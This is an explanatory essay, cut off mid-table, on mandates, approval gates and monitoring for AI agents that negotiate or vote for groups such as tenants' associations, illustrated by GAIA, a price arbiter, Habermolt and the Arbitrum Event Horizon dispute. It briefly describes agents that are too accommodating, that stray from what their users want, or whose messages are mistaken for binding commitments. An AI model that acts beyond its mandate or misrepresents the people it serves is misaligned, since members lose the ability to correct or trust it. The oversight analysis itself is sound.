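# Human approval and oversight of AI agents that propose terms or negotiate for groups

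## How an AI agent acts for a group, and where people can refuse

An AI agent that negotiates for a group is software, usually built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), that drafts terms for the group or bargains on its behalf. The group may be a tenants' association, a trade union, a cooperative or an online community. The deal will bind the group's members. Human approval and oversight means the rules that let members see what the agent is doing, correct it, and reject the terms it brings back.

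Union practice shows the basic safeguard for groups that bargain through representatives, which is that members must approve a deal before it binds anyone. In April 2026, negotiators for 32BJ, a union of New York building workers, and for the building owners announced a four-year contract for 34,000 doorpersons, porters and others. Our Town Downtown's *Strike Averted* (2026) reported that the contract was still tentative, even though the heads of both sides had presented it together, because the rank and file had until May 28 to approve it. Member approval matters more when an AI agent negotiates, because the agent can produce terms much faster than members can read them.

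### Drafting inside the group, bargaining outside it

An agent can serve a group in two ways. One is to draft a common position by gathering members' views and writing a statement the whole group can endorse. The conflict is among the members, not with an outside opponent. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe Habermolt, a platform of this kind that they built and opened to the public. Each user gets an AI agent that speaks only for them. It interviews the user, joins debates, and ranks the consensus statements that agents have proposed. The highest-ranked statement wins. The accompanying paper, *Habermolt* (2026), reduces the design of such systems to three questions: how views enter the system, how it combines them, and how people revise what their agents have submitted on their behalf.

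The other job is to bargain with a counterparty, an outside person or body that wants something different and can walk away or refuse to meet at all. In Tacoma, Washington, renters in six apartment buildings voted to form unions over the winter and spring of 2026, and KNKX's *‘Stronger together’* (2026) reported in May that the landlords were still refusing to meet them. In Cincinnati, a dozen renters joined a tenants' union to negotiate with the buyer of their building. WCPO's *'A model contract'* describes the 25-page lease at issue, which freezes their rents for 12 months.

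Success in bargaining is hard to recognise, because an agent can always close a deal by giving enough away. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which agents bargain for fictional users, concludes that an agreement does not certify faithful representation. Secrecy also creates a conflict between drafting terms and negotiating them. To draft well, an agent needs to know the worst terms each member would accept. A landlord who learned those limits would offer nothing better. An agent that does both jobs therefore holds the group's most sensitive information while exchanging messages with the party that would gain most from it.

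### A renovation and a rent rise

Suppose a tenants' association of 100 households has an AI agent bargain with the landlord over a renovation programme. A rent rise of x percent would pay for the work, and a larger rise would pay for more of it. The households' preferred rises are spread evenly from 0 percent, for a household that would rather leave the building as it is, to 10 percent, for one that wants the full programme and will pay for it. The package is the complete set of terms that goes to the members for a decision, including x, the list of works, the dates, and anything else the agent and the landlord have settled. If the members reject the package, the status quo holds, which here means no renovation and no rise.

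Dutch law has a real rule close to this. *Wat zegt de wet over het Renovatievoorstel*, a leaflet from the Amsterdam housing association Eigen Haard, explains that a landlord who wants to renovate must put a written proposal to the tenants. In a complex of more than ten homes, once 70 percent of the tenants agree, the law presumes the proposal reasonable and the tenants must cooperate. A court can still review the proposal when a tenant refuses. Van de Klift adds in a commentary on the same law that even when the judge finds the renovation reasonable, the tenant does not automatically owe the higher rent. A dissenter may therefore have to put up with the works, but the price as a rule needs the dissenter's own consent. The association in the example here does not separate the two, so a package that passes binds every household to both the works and the price.

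### Why a group is harder to serve than one client

A lawyer with one client can ask the client about an offer and follow new instructions if the client has a change of heart. An agent for 100 households has no single person whose answer settles the matter. If one household wants no rise and another wants 10 percent, any figure the agent proposes will disappoint at least one of them. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each household's wishes. If the members leave that open, the people who built the agent will have decided it for them, perhaps without noticing.

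Most members will also pay little attention. On Habermolt, users could return at any time to edit what their agents had said for them, and Low and Duys emailed users to point out the position each was most likely to dispute. Getting people to come back was still at least as hard as representing them or combining their views. Low and Duys think this was partly because few people check on an agent when the outcome changes nothing for them. A rent rise should hold attention better than an online debate, though how much better is unclear. Checking takes time whatever the stakes, and *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, by CIP, a group that surveys the public on how to govern AI, treats the trade-off between oversight and effort as one that design cannot fully remove.

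So any procedure needs a rule for people who don't answer. The Dutch rule counts all tenants, so a household that never answers has the same effect as one that refuses. Internetconsultatie.nl's *Regeldrukeffecten aanpassing instemmingsrecht en initiatiefrecht* examines the administrative burden of a government proposal to change this for energy-saving works. The proposal would count only the tenants who respond, provided at least half of all tenants do. It would also treat such works as reasonable where the tenants' representatives have given the necessary consent. The second change matters more here because it moves the power to refuse from households towards whoever speaks for them.

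Finally, a group's deal binds the people who voted against it. An outvoted household has to pay, whereas a single client who dislikes the terms can decline to sign. Better prediction does not remove this problem, because even if an agent correctly guessed how all 100 households would vote, they would still not have voted. Low and Duys accept that knowing a person's preferences does not give an agent on their platform that person's authority to act on them.

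### Deliberative democracy

Deliberative democracy offers one influential account of why an outvoted household might have reason to accept the result. It holds that collective decisions gain legitimacy from reasoned exchange among the people they affect, and that counting votes is not enough. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) associates the tradition above all with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted the "unforced force of the better argument" to win out over coercion and bargaining power. The standard example is the citizens' assembly, in which a representative sample of citizens meets to discuss a contested issue and recommend a decision. Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) lists the usual tools, including expert briefings, working groups, moderators and votes, and gives the French climate convention of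 2020 as an example.

Critics reply that real discussions carry over society's inequalities, so people with status and information get more of a hearing. Assemblies are also slow and expensive, and seat only a few dozen people. For the tenants, the ideal would mean that a household opposed to any rise hears why its neighbours want new windows and gets to answer them before it loses the vote. The ideal fits the drafting job well but the talks with the landlord much less well, because the landlord's offer depends on what each side can hold out for, and bargaining power is one of the things Habermas wanted deliberation to overcome.

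It is also unclear how much of the benefit remains when agents speak for people. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people help set a budget for AI safety in three ways: by joining the discussion themselves, by sending an agent to speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in reported satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. But the other four participants in the "direct" discussion were also AI agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about what people gain from arguing with other people.

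### The path of a deal

A deal for the tenants' association passes through seven steps. Some include an approval gate, which a proposal cannot pass until specified people accept it.

1. The members, or a committee they have elected, give the agent a mandate: written limits on what it may discuss, offer and agree to, and for how long. They can stop the process by refusing to grant one, or by withdrawing it later. The landlord can stop it by refusing to talk.

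2. The agent collects the members' views. A household can decline to answer, or correct what the agent has recorded about it. Neither stops the deal, and a household that stays silent here may find that the draft ignores it.

3. The agent drafts terms and bargains over them with the landlord until there is a provisional deal. Either side can break off. On the tenants' side this power belongs to the committee, and the agent itself must halt when the talks reach the edge of its mandate.

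4. Individual members accept, edit or reject the terms that concern them. A tenant whose kitchen the builders would remove might have to agree to that item first. If the rules require that tenant's consent, one refusal blocks the item. If they only invite comments, a refusal sends the draft back for another look at most.

5. Reviewers check the package before the vote. They may be a surveyor and a lawyer, or a panel of tenants drawn by lot. Reviewers with a gate can hold the package back; reviewers without one can only attach a warning.

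6. The members vote. This is ratification, the vote that turns a provisional deal into a binding one. The package fails if its share of the votes falls below the threshold, and the vote does not count if turnout falls below the quorum, the required minimum.

7. The deal takes effect, at once or after a veto window, a fixed period in which people with the right to do so can still stop it. When the window closes without a veto, the deal starts by itself. After that a household can only leave or press for new terms.

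Refusing gets harder as the process goes on. A committee that declines to grant a mandate loses only an afternoon. By the time of the vote, the landlord and the committee may have spent months on the package, and a household that wants a smaller rise must choose between the proposed terms and no renovation. If members had no say earlier, a final vote therefore protects them less than it appears to, because they can reject the package but not change it.

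The path also has to make clear who can agree to terms. Sukheja's *Woman evicted from North Carolina home* describes a tenant in Raleigh who owed nearly $4,000 and asked whether she could pay on November 30. The landlord's AI assistant replied that the date "works", but an eviction notice followed on November 16. The landlord's spokesman said that a court had already ruled in October and that the emails about the debt did not change its order. The tenant said she had planned around a written promise. On either account, she mistook the assistant's message for a decision it had no power to make. Either side can make the same mistake when an association's agent bargains, so both need to know, before the first offer, that the agent's acceptance is provisional and whose acceptance is final.

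### Advisor, Coach and Delegate

At each step, a person can also work more or less closely with the AI. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three modes and tests them on people trading coloured chips in groups of three.

An AI Advisor recommends an offer or a reply and gives its reasons, and the person accepts or changes the recommendation before anything is sent. A Coach comments on an offer the person has written, and the person can ignore the comments. A Delegate decides and acts alone. In the experiment, users could read the Delegate's reasons for a move but could not veto or change it. When asked which mode they would want again, 44 percent of the 243 participants chose the Advisor and 19 percent chose the Delegate.

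Zhu and colleagues took the three modes from an older line of engineering research. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale of automation, from full human control to full machine control. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues reworked the scale in 2000 into a model that separates types of automation from levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) retraces this history. A recent successor, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch.

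The undersea scale describes one operator and one machine, so it only partly fits an association. The same agent can be an Advisor to the committee, which approves each offer before the landlord sees it, and a Delegate to the other households, which learn of the offers afterwards. Its mode can also change between steps, so that it negotiates freely within its mandate but can only make a recommendation once the package reaches the vote. Calling an agent an "Advisor" therefore means little without specifying whom it advises and at which step. The label also does not guarantee that anyone exercises the control it implies. If a member approves every suggestion unread, the agent is in practice a Delegate. Low and Duys warn that on their own platform, an agent that nobody returns to correct ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

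## The mandate: what the agent may discuss, offer and sign

An instruction such as "get us a good deal on the renovation" leaves the agent to decide what a good deal is. It also gives members no standard to judge the agent by if they later think it went too far. A mandate replaces that instruction with written limits, which the group has to choose well and then find a way to enforce.

### What goes into a mandate

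A mandate starts with the subjects the agent may discuss. An agent allowed to discuss a renovation should not discuss one household's rent arrears, even if the landlord offers to write them off in return for a quick agreement. Each term under discussion also needs its own limit. If the tenants' committee caps only the rent increase, the agent could accept nine months of scaffolding to lower that increase by half a percentage point.

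A limit differs from a reserve value, which is the worst figure the group would accept rather than have no deal. A committee that would go as far as 5 percent can let the agent offer up to 4 percent without telling it the higher figure, so the agent cannot leak it. The drawback is delay, because the agent has to stop and ask the committee whenever the landlord holds out for more than 4 percent.

The mandate should rule out some concessions whatever the landlord offers in return, such as telling it which households oppose the works. The mandate should also list triggers, events that oblige the agent to stop and consult the members or their committee. The agent will face unforeseen decisions alone if there are too few triggers, and the committee will start approving requests without reading them if there are too many. Finally, the mandate needs an expiry date, after which the agent has no authority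 unless the members renew the mandate.

For the 100 households, a short mandate might read:

1. The agent may discuss the renovation, its timetable, temporary housing during the works, and the rent rise that pays for them. It may not discuss any household's arrears, income or tenancy.
2. It may propose a rise of up to 4 percent, up to 15 working days of works inside any one home, and a start date after 1 March.
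3. It may not promise a household's consent to works in that household's home, give up any tenant's right to repairs, or reveal how any household has answered.
4. It must stop and ask the committee if the landlord wants more than 4 percent, raises a new subject, sets a deadline of less than 14 days, or asks for a final commitment.
5. Its messages commit nobody. A deal binds the association only after the members ratify it, and the agent's first message to the landlord must state this.
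6. The mandate ends after 90 days. Only the members can renew or widen it.

The committee's reserve value of 5 percent goes in a separate note that the agent never receives. The landlord should get a copy of clauses 1, 5 and 6, while the figures in clauses 2 and 4 stay private. The association should disclose the expiry date because of the law on authority, even though a landlord who knows the date can try to stall until then.

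### When an agent's word binds the group

Under English and American law, a human representative can bind a group in two main ways. The representative has actual authority if the group granted it, and apparent authority if the group's own words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that it had. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), the English Court of Appeal made a company pay architects whom one of its directors had hired. The board had never appointed him managing director, but it had let him act as one.

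A private cap therefore protects the tenants less than it appears. Suppose the committee writes to the landlord that the agent "handles the renovation for us", and the agent then accepts 6 percent. The landlord can argue that it reasonably took this as the association's acceptance, since nobody had told it about the cap. It could argue the same if the agent accepted after the mandate expired and nobody had told the landlord the expiry date.

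An AI agent is not a representative in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Users therefore cannot avoid liability by blaming the program. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger won for negligent misrepresentation, so the case does not settle when a chatbot's promise creates a contract.

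The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took up that question in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system formed it and no person reviewed each step. The system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure for attributing actions. A party cannot rely on an action if it knew, or should have known, that the system's user could not reasonably have expected that action. A landlord who tricked the agent into accepting a 40 percent rise would therefore be in a weak position, much weaker than that of a landlord who got 4.5 percent.

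The provision on agreed procedures is the most useful one for a tenants' association, because it lets the two sides agree at the outset that only a signed record of the members' vote counts as acceptance. The model law does not specify who within a group may authorise the agent. Small associations have a further difficulty because in English law an unincorporated association is not a legal person, so a contract made in its name binds only the people who authorised it. A majority can bind an outvoted household only if some rule gives it that power, such as a constitution the household accepted on joining or a statute like the Dutch one on renovations.

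If a representative signs expressly "subject to ratification", the other side can also withdraw before the vote, which members may not expect. *Watson v Davies* (1931) held this because neither side has a contract yet. If the representative instead signs outright without authority, the group can adopt the deal afterwards, and the adoption takes effect from the date of signing. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), the other side tried to withdraw in the meantime and failed. A tenants' association that needs four weeks to put a package to its members should therefore get a separate promise from the landlord to keep the offer open. In England, such a promise usually needs a payment or a deed to be enforceable.

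### GAIA: checking each message before it goes out

So it is important to catch an unauthorised acceptance before the landlord reads it. *GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) proposes a protocol for companies whose AI agents deal with suppliers or job candidates. In its purchasing example, the agent may ask questions, summarise options and draft non-binding proposals. It needs a person's approval to agree to a price, a volume or exclusivity, or to use binding language.

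The agent first has to learn enough to bargain sensibly. Zhao and Li measure this with a task-completeness index:

TCI = required facts learned / required facts in total

The agent may not start bargaining until the index reaches a set level, 0.7 by default. Suppose the tenants' committee lists six facts: the works, their cost, the rise the landlord wants, the start date, the duration, and where people would live in the meantime. After four answers the index is 4/6, or about 0.67, so the agent must ask at least one more question. This is meant to stop it from naming a figure before it knows what the money would buy. The index can never fall, which is a weakness. If a landlord answers all six questions and then rewrites the list of works, the index stays at 1, although the tenants no longer know what they would be paying for. Zhao and Li do send the agent back to asking questions when it receives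 contradictory answers, which helps if the agent notices the contradiction.

Once bargaining starts, software checks every draft. If a draft contains binding language, the software rewrites it in tentative terms and holds it for approval. It also holds any draft that exceeds the agent's limits. In a hiring example, a manager has authorised a salary of $80,000 to $100,000 and the candidate asks for $105,000. The agent can neither accept nor refuse. It sends the manager a summary with three options (counter at $100,000, seek a bigger budget, or continue the search) and the likely downside of each, then waits. The agent also stops when two or three rounds bring no new information, when the other side turns hostile, or when it suspects manipulation.

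A tenants' committee could use that summary almost unchanged. The message check is harder to rely on because it depends on software detecting commitments. Zhao and Li acknowledge that detectors trained on particular phrases can miss paraphrases. They could easily miss a reply as short as the Raleigh assistant's "works".

When the other side asks for too much, Zhao and Li also suggest in GAIA that the agent state its approved range and offer to seek permission for more. A negotiator would normally keep that range private, because a landlord who hears "our approved range is 2 to 4 percent" will not settle for 3. The tenants' agent should say only that it has to consult.

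The protocol also assumes one human decision-maker, whose corrections override the system's tactical suggestions, so an association would first have to decide whose corrections count. Zhao and Li did not test GAIA on people. They call it a conceptual blueprint and leave large-scale trials to future work, including comparing different information thresholds and running the system with the commitment check switched off.

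### The arbiter: taking the price away from the model

Another approach is to prevent the language model from setting any binding number. In Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), Babak Hodjat, the IT company's chief AI officer, describes a demonstration in which AI agents look for travel deals and talk to sellers, but ordinary code sets the price. The buyer's side specifies the product it wants and a private spending ceiling in a mandate that nobody can change afterwards. The seller's side submits a sealed bid with a private minimum price. The language models cannot fill in either figure, partly because Hodjat worries that they are too accommodating and would agree to bad terms to please each other.

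Call the buyer's ceiling B and the seller's floor S. The arbiter sets U to B or the seller's list price, whichever is lower, so that nobody pays more than the list price. If S is above U, there is no deal. Otherwise it picks the price p that maximises

(U − p) × (p − S)

which is the product of the two sides' gains. The gains always add up to U − S, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The best price is therefore the midpoint, (U + S)/2, rounded down to the cent. This is a simple case of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula in bargaining theory.

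In Hodjat's example, a holiday has a list price of $1,050, the seller would accept $910, and the buyer would pay up to $1,000. U is then $1,000 and the price is $955, which leaves each side $45 better off than its limit. If the buyer's limit were $900, there would be no agreement. After the price is agreed, a separate approval, which the buyer controls, is still needed before the system holds any money or settles the purchase. For a group, the members' vote would replace that approval.

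The formula rewards dishonesty, as Hodjat acknowledges. A buyer who claims a ceiling of $920 instead of $1,000 pays $915 instead of $955, but loses the holiday if the seller's floor is above $920. The price can also reveal private limits. A buyer whose ceiling, U, was $1,000 and who sees a price of $955 can work out that the seller's floor was 2 × 955 − 1,000, or $910.

This leak is worse for a group that votes afterwards. Suppose the landlord would accept 3 percent, the tenants' ceiling is 5, and the arbiter returns the midpoint, 4. If the members reject that figure, the landlord can double it, subtract its own floor of 3, and start the next round knowing that the tenants would have gone to 5. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a follow-up demonstration with a hotel booking, in which the software restricts repeated negotiations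 over identical terms so that an agent cannot find the hotel's floor by trial and error. That restriction does not help when a single result is enough to calculate the limit.

The arbiter also handles only price. Hodjat says it may leave out terms such as timing, quality and cancellation, and a renovation package consists largely of such terms. Both posts describe demonstrations, and neither reports a trial with people spending their own money. The tenants could still apply the principle by having software check the rent in every outgoing offer against the cap, which the language model cannot change.

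### Event Horizon: when the operator changes the job

In the best-documented dispute over an AI agent's mandate, the operator itself changed the agents' purpose, so message checks and price formulas would not have prevented it. The dispute took place in the Arbitrum DAO, a decentralized autonomous organization. Members of a DAO vote with tokens, and software carries out their decisions on a blockchain. Many holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB, lend their votes to delegates, the people and firms who follow the DAO's affairs closely.

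In *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024), the company Event Horizon asked for the voting power of 7 million ARB from the DAO's treasury. It wanted to bring in "tens of thousands of small voters" who stayed away because their few tokens could not affect a result. Anyone with a free pass could join the pool, and the whole block would vote the way most participants chose, so those who voted would also decide for those who did not. If 15 people voted on a yes-or-no question, 8 of them could direct all 7 million votes.

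The DAO agreed in September 2024, for one year, on terms that were sound in several respects. It kept ownership of the tokens and could take them back with only a vote on Snapshot, an off-chain polling service, whereas granting them had required an on-chain vote. A committee could force the pool to abstain. Event Horizon announced in the proposal's forum thread, *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, that the MSS, an existing group that held funds for the DAO, would take over the tokens and the committee's power to force abstention. L2BEAT, a research firm and delegate, voted in favour but warned in the same thread that it would call a vote to recover the tokens if only a handful of people ended up controlling the pool's votes.

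Few people came. In early 2025 the company announced on the forum that it was moving to AI voting agents, with each participant's agent voting according to their stated priorities. These were personal agents in Habermolt's sense, but they cast real votes. Event Horizon (2024), whose update thread began the previous autumn, argued that its mandate had always been to let more people be heard. It saw no real difference between pressing a button and telling an agent how to vote, and it promised that users could override their agent at any time. One user replied that every attempt to do so had failed. A delegate called the change "simply unacceptable" because the DAO had approved something else, and asked for a new vote.

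The disagreement was over whether the mandate only called for more participation, which agents were a new way to achieve, or also required people to decide for themselves, in which case Event Horizon had given itself a different job. The original proposal supports the stricter reading, since it described a block that would vote with the "collective cognition" of hundreds of pass holders, but it did not rule out software. It promised reports twice a year on the number of voters and the participation rate, but gave no figure below which the experiment would count as a failure. A clause stating that only votes cast by people counted towards the goal would have settled most of the argument in advance.

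### Counting voters and counting agents

Turnout figures for the pool vary widely, mainly because they come from different dates and count different things. All but the last two rows below come from the update thread.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delegation | about 7 | typical voters per proposal |
| October 2024 | 15.2 | average voters over the last five proposals |
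| December 2024 | about 18 | voters per proposal |
| First six months | 10 to 15 | average voters per proposal, as the company later gave it |
| Early 2025 | 80 to 90 | a delegate's count for the latest three proposals |
| Early 2025 | over 100, then 150 | turnout after the switch to agents |
| Around June 2025 | 187 | active agents, according to another delegate |
| Around June 2025 | 218 | votes in the pool's ballot on its own future |

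The six-month average is lower than December's figure and at or below October's, so those two updates probably covered weeks with above-average turnout. By any of these counts, the pool fell far short of the roughly 2,600 voters that Event Horizon had projected. The company had routed all voting through the agents, which kept voting until someone stopped them, so the later numbers measure how many people had set up an agent at some point and do not show that more people were taking part. SEEDGov, a delegate, wrote in the thread on the cut that it could not tell who controlled the 187 agents when barely 18 people had voted in December.

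### The vote on the changed mandate

In May 2025 L2BEAT put forward its *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, as it had warned it would. The proposal offered three choices: accept the move to agents and leave the delegation at 7 million, accept it and cut the delegation to 100,000, or end the arrangement. Event Horizon supported holding the vote and left the amount to the delegates. No option required the company to go back to human voters, and none set the delegation between 100,000 and 7 million, although one delegate had asked for choices of 500,000 and 1 million.

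GFX Labs, a delegate, recommended the cut, arguing that the company had missed its original goal and that the DAO could restore votes if the agents proved useful. Kpk voted to end the delegation because a changed purpose needed a new proposal and its own evaluation. Some delegates hesitated because the DAO was struggling to get enough votes for its decisions to count, and the pool reliably supplied 7 million votes. By then others had come to depend on the agents' votes, which made the arrangement harder to end, even for people who disliked it.

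Voting ran from 29 May to 5 June. According to the voting record in L2BEAT's *Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the result was:

| Option | Votes (ARB) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 7 million | 997,920 | 0.5% |
| Cut to 100,000 | 139.13 million | 69.8% |
| End the delegation | 15.84 million | 7.9% |
| Abstain | 43.45 million | 21.8% |

Event Horizon's pool also backed the cut, by 189 votes to 25 for keeping the full amount and 3 for ending it, with 1 abstention. Nobody outside the company could tell how many of those votes followed a specific instruction from a person. The pool's votes did not decide the result, since the full block would have made up only about 5 percent of the winning total. A post in the *Proposal to Adjust* thread reported that the MSS afterwards began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury.

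The DAO had approved the change after the fact but removed almost all the power that went with it. The custody arrangement and the easy recall both worked, but monitoring was weaker. One delegate complained that L2BEAT should not have had to hold the company to account. If no delegate had been willing to do that work unpaid, the agents might have kept 7 million votes for the rest of the year.

### Expiry and renewal

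The delegation of the remaining 100,000 ARB also had an end date. Under an early draft of the plan, it would have continued after a year unless the DAO voted to take its tokens back. The version that passed made renewal "non-optimistic", meaning the delegation would lapse unless the DAO voted to extend it. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, it expired around September 2025 without renewal. That secondhand account treats the lapse as the community's verdict on the agents and leaves out the June vote, although only one-seventieth of the original delegation remained by September.

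Lapse by default suits a group whose members rarely check on their agent, because the agent's authority ends unless they renew it. But if the tenants' 90 days run out when the landlord is close to agreeing, the association has to call a meeting or lose momentum, and a landlord who knows this may stall. The committee can reduce this risk by asking members to vote on renewal after 60 days. It can send them a short account of what the agent has offered so far and any change the committee wants in the agent's task, so that they can review the mandate before extending it.

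Whoever has the power to stop the agent can also lose that power before the mandate ends. In the week of the vote on Event Horizon, the DAO's delegates were also voting on whether to close the MSS, which held the tokens and could force the pool to abstain. A later proposal, *Consolidate Idle USDC to the ATMC's Stablecoin Balance*, records a transfer of $670,543.50 in digital dollars to the Arbitrum Foundation as part of that closure. A tenants' committee can resign or lose an election during talks, so the mandate should name who takes over its power to stop the agent, and suspend the agent's authority if nobody does.

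## How members' views reach the agent

A mandate limits what the agent may agree to, but it does not specify what each of the 100 households wants. The agent can ask for direct answers, such as a vote on whether a 4 percent rise is acceptable, or interview each household about the renovation. It can also infer a household's view from a stored profile of what the household has said before. This saves the household effort, but the agent has to guess more. Personal agents, which speak or vote for a single member, often work this way.

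### Votes, interviews and profiles

The agent has the least to interpret when members answer questions directly. On Pol.is, a consultation platform that *Habermolt* uses for comparison, participants vote on short statements, and software maps where they agree and disagree. But a vote records only a member's answer to the question asked. A household that votes against 4 percent, for example, might accept it if the builders stayed out of the kitchen.

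An interview can bring out that condition, though the interviewer's choice of questions affects the answers. In an example from Low and Duys, a parent leans towards banning social media for under-15s when the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it when the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. A tenant's view would probably shift in a similar way depending on whether the agent asked about draughty windows or next year's rent. The committee can reduce this effect by approving the questions in advance and putting the same ones to every household.

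A stored profile takes none of the household's time when a new question comes up, but the agent has to fill the gaps with something. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model what it uses. Let θ be the member's real preference and μ the view the language model would express if it knew nothing about the member. On average, the member's representative then expresses

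λ × θ + (1 − λ) × μ

where the weight λ rises from 0, for a member who reveals nothing, to 1, for a member who reveals everything. Suppose a household wants a rise of 2 percent and the model's default is 5. With a weight of 0.4, the representative asks for 3.8 percent. If all 100 households stay silent, the group appears to want 5 percent, whatever the households really want.

In the model, the group's decision is the average of what the representatives express, and each member weighs how far that decision is from their own preference against the effort of explaining themselves. Two members on opposite sides of the default both reveal more, because each has to offset the other's influence. When two members are on the same side, each is tempted to let the other do the explaining.

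Members whose views match the default can gain from this arrangement. If one household wants 5 percent and another wants 9, and they meet and split the difference, they settle on 7. Suppose instead that each has a representative, with the default at 5 and a weight of 0.5 for the second household. The second household's representative then asks for 7, and the average falls to 6, which is closer to what the first household wants even though it told its representative nothing. Chen and colleagues analyse only two members with a single number each, using mathematics and simulation, so real members may not follow the incentives in the model.

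### The same-outcome test

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose that an agent represents a person faithfully if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with that person present. They reject word-for-word imitation as a standard. It would require a household's agent to copy the household's spelling and tone, which is unnecessary. Comparing single replies would also miss how small errors in what the agent says can build up over several rounds of discussion.

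In simplified form, their measure is

D = max | E[Q(outcome with the person)] − E[Q(outcome with the agent)] |

Here Q scores how much the participants gain from an outcome, and E is the average over many runs, because the same discussion can end in different ways. The maximum is over all the decision procedures and scoring functions under consideration. A perfect representative has a D of zero, even if the final text differs in ways that nobody cares about.

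The experiment used records from trials of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that writes group statements. In those trials, British participants in groups of three to five wrote opinions on a political question, then criticised a draft statement, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained language models on 1,332 of these discussions to write the critiques, then tested them on 330 others with different people and questions. Jarrett and colleagues replaced only the critiques, so every representative started from an opinion its person had written.

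One participant had supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The smaller trained model, with 1 billion parameters, generated a reply agreeing with the draft and saying that it captured the nuances well. The larger one, with 30 billion, repeated the warning. Replacing one or all of the critiques with output from trained models lowered the estimated payoffs little or not at all, whereas using untrained models lowered them significantly. Participants did not judge whether the agent had represented them; a separate model estimated the payoffs, and another AI compared the final statements.

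Replacing one person changed the final statement less than replacing the whole group, even when the replacement was poor. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tends to disregard outlier critiques. The same-outcome test is therefore weak when a procedure ignores someone, because any agent can then pass as that person's representative. Among 100 households, one vote rarely changes the result, so an agent could vote at random for a household and still pass almost every time. An association that uses the test should replace many households at once and also compare each agent's answers with its own household's.

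Jarrett and colleagues trained small models to simulate decisions before a procedure goes into use. They do not advocate using the models in place of people who are accountable for a decision.

### Habermolt: from interview to winning statement

On Habermolt, the interview is an informal chat in which the agent asks one question at a time. The agent saves whatever seems to reveal the user's values in a memory, a free-text document that it uses in every debate. The user sets how often the agent checks the open debates, and the agent joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. The user can also send the agent into a particular debate, in which case the agent first interviews the user about that topic.

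The agent then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. It is instructed to state a clear position first and to avoid hedges such as "however". If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent is supposed to say that it has no clear position. Any agent can then read all the opinions and write a candidate statement that the whole group might endorse, and every agent ranks all the candidates.

Habermolt picks the winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs. Suppose the tenants must choose which works come first, and 40 households rank windows, heating, roof; 35 rank heating, roof, windows; and 25 rank roof, windows, heating. The pairs come out as follows:

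| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows against heating | Windows, 65 to 35 |
| Heating against roof | Heating, 75 to 25 |
| Roof against windows | Roof, 60 to 40 |

Every option loses to another one, so direct comparison doesn't produce a winner. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, which are chains of direct wins, and gives each chain the strength of its weakest win. Windows beats heating directly with a strength of 65. Heating beats windows only indirectly. It beats roof with a strength of 75, and roof beats windows with a strength of 60, so the chain has a strength of 60. Windows therefore ranks above heating. It also ranks above roof, because the chain from windows through heating to roof has a strength of 65, while roof's direct win over windows has a strength of 60. Since windows ranks above both other options, the method chooses it. If one option had beaten both others directly,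 the method would have chosen that option.

Debates on Habermolt have no rounds and stay open until their creator closes them. When an agent adds a statement, the software inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Agents can move the new statement up or down the next time they run. Until then, neither the user nor the agent has chosen its position in their ranking. The software also recalculates the winner whenever a user edits an opinion, a ranking or a statement. An association that adopted this system would need a closing date, since a landlord cannot respond to a position that may change at any time.

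Weekly emails prompt users to check on their agents. An AI judge compares the agent's unreviewed actions with the stored memory and picks the action most likely to misrepresent the user for the email to highlight. This can catch an agent that strays from its memory, but if the memory is wrong, the judge will tend to approve an opinion that repeats the error.

Low and Duys acknowledge that people could game the system by sending several agents or by making their agent take a more extreme position. A tenants' association could prevent the first by allowing only one agent per household. Exaggeration is harder to stop, and it also affects interviews and direct statements.

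### What the Habermolt records show

By late May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To see whether agents expressed distinct views, *Habermolt* converts each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the opinions in each deliberation are. A score of 1 means the closest possible match.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
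|---|---|---|
| Alone, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| Alone, on an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

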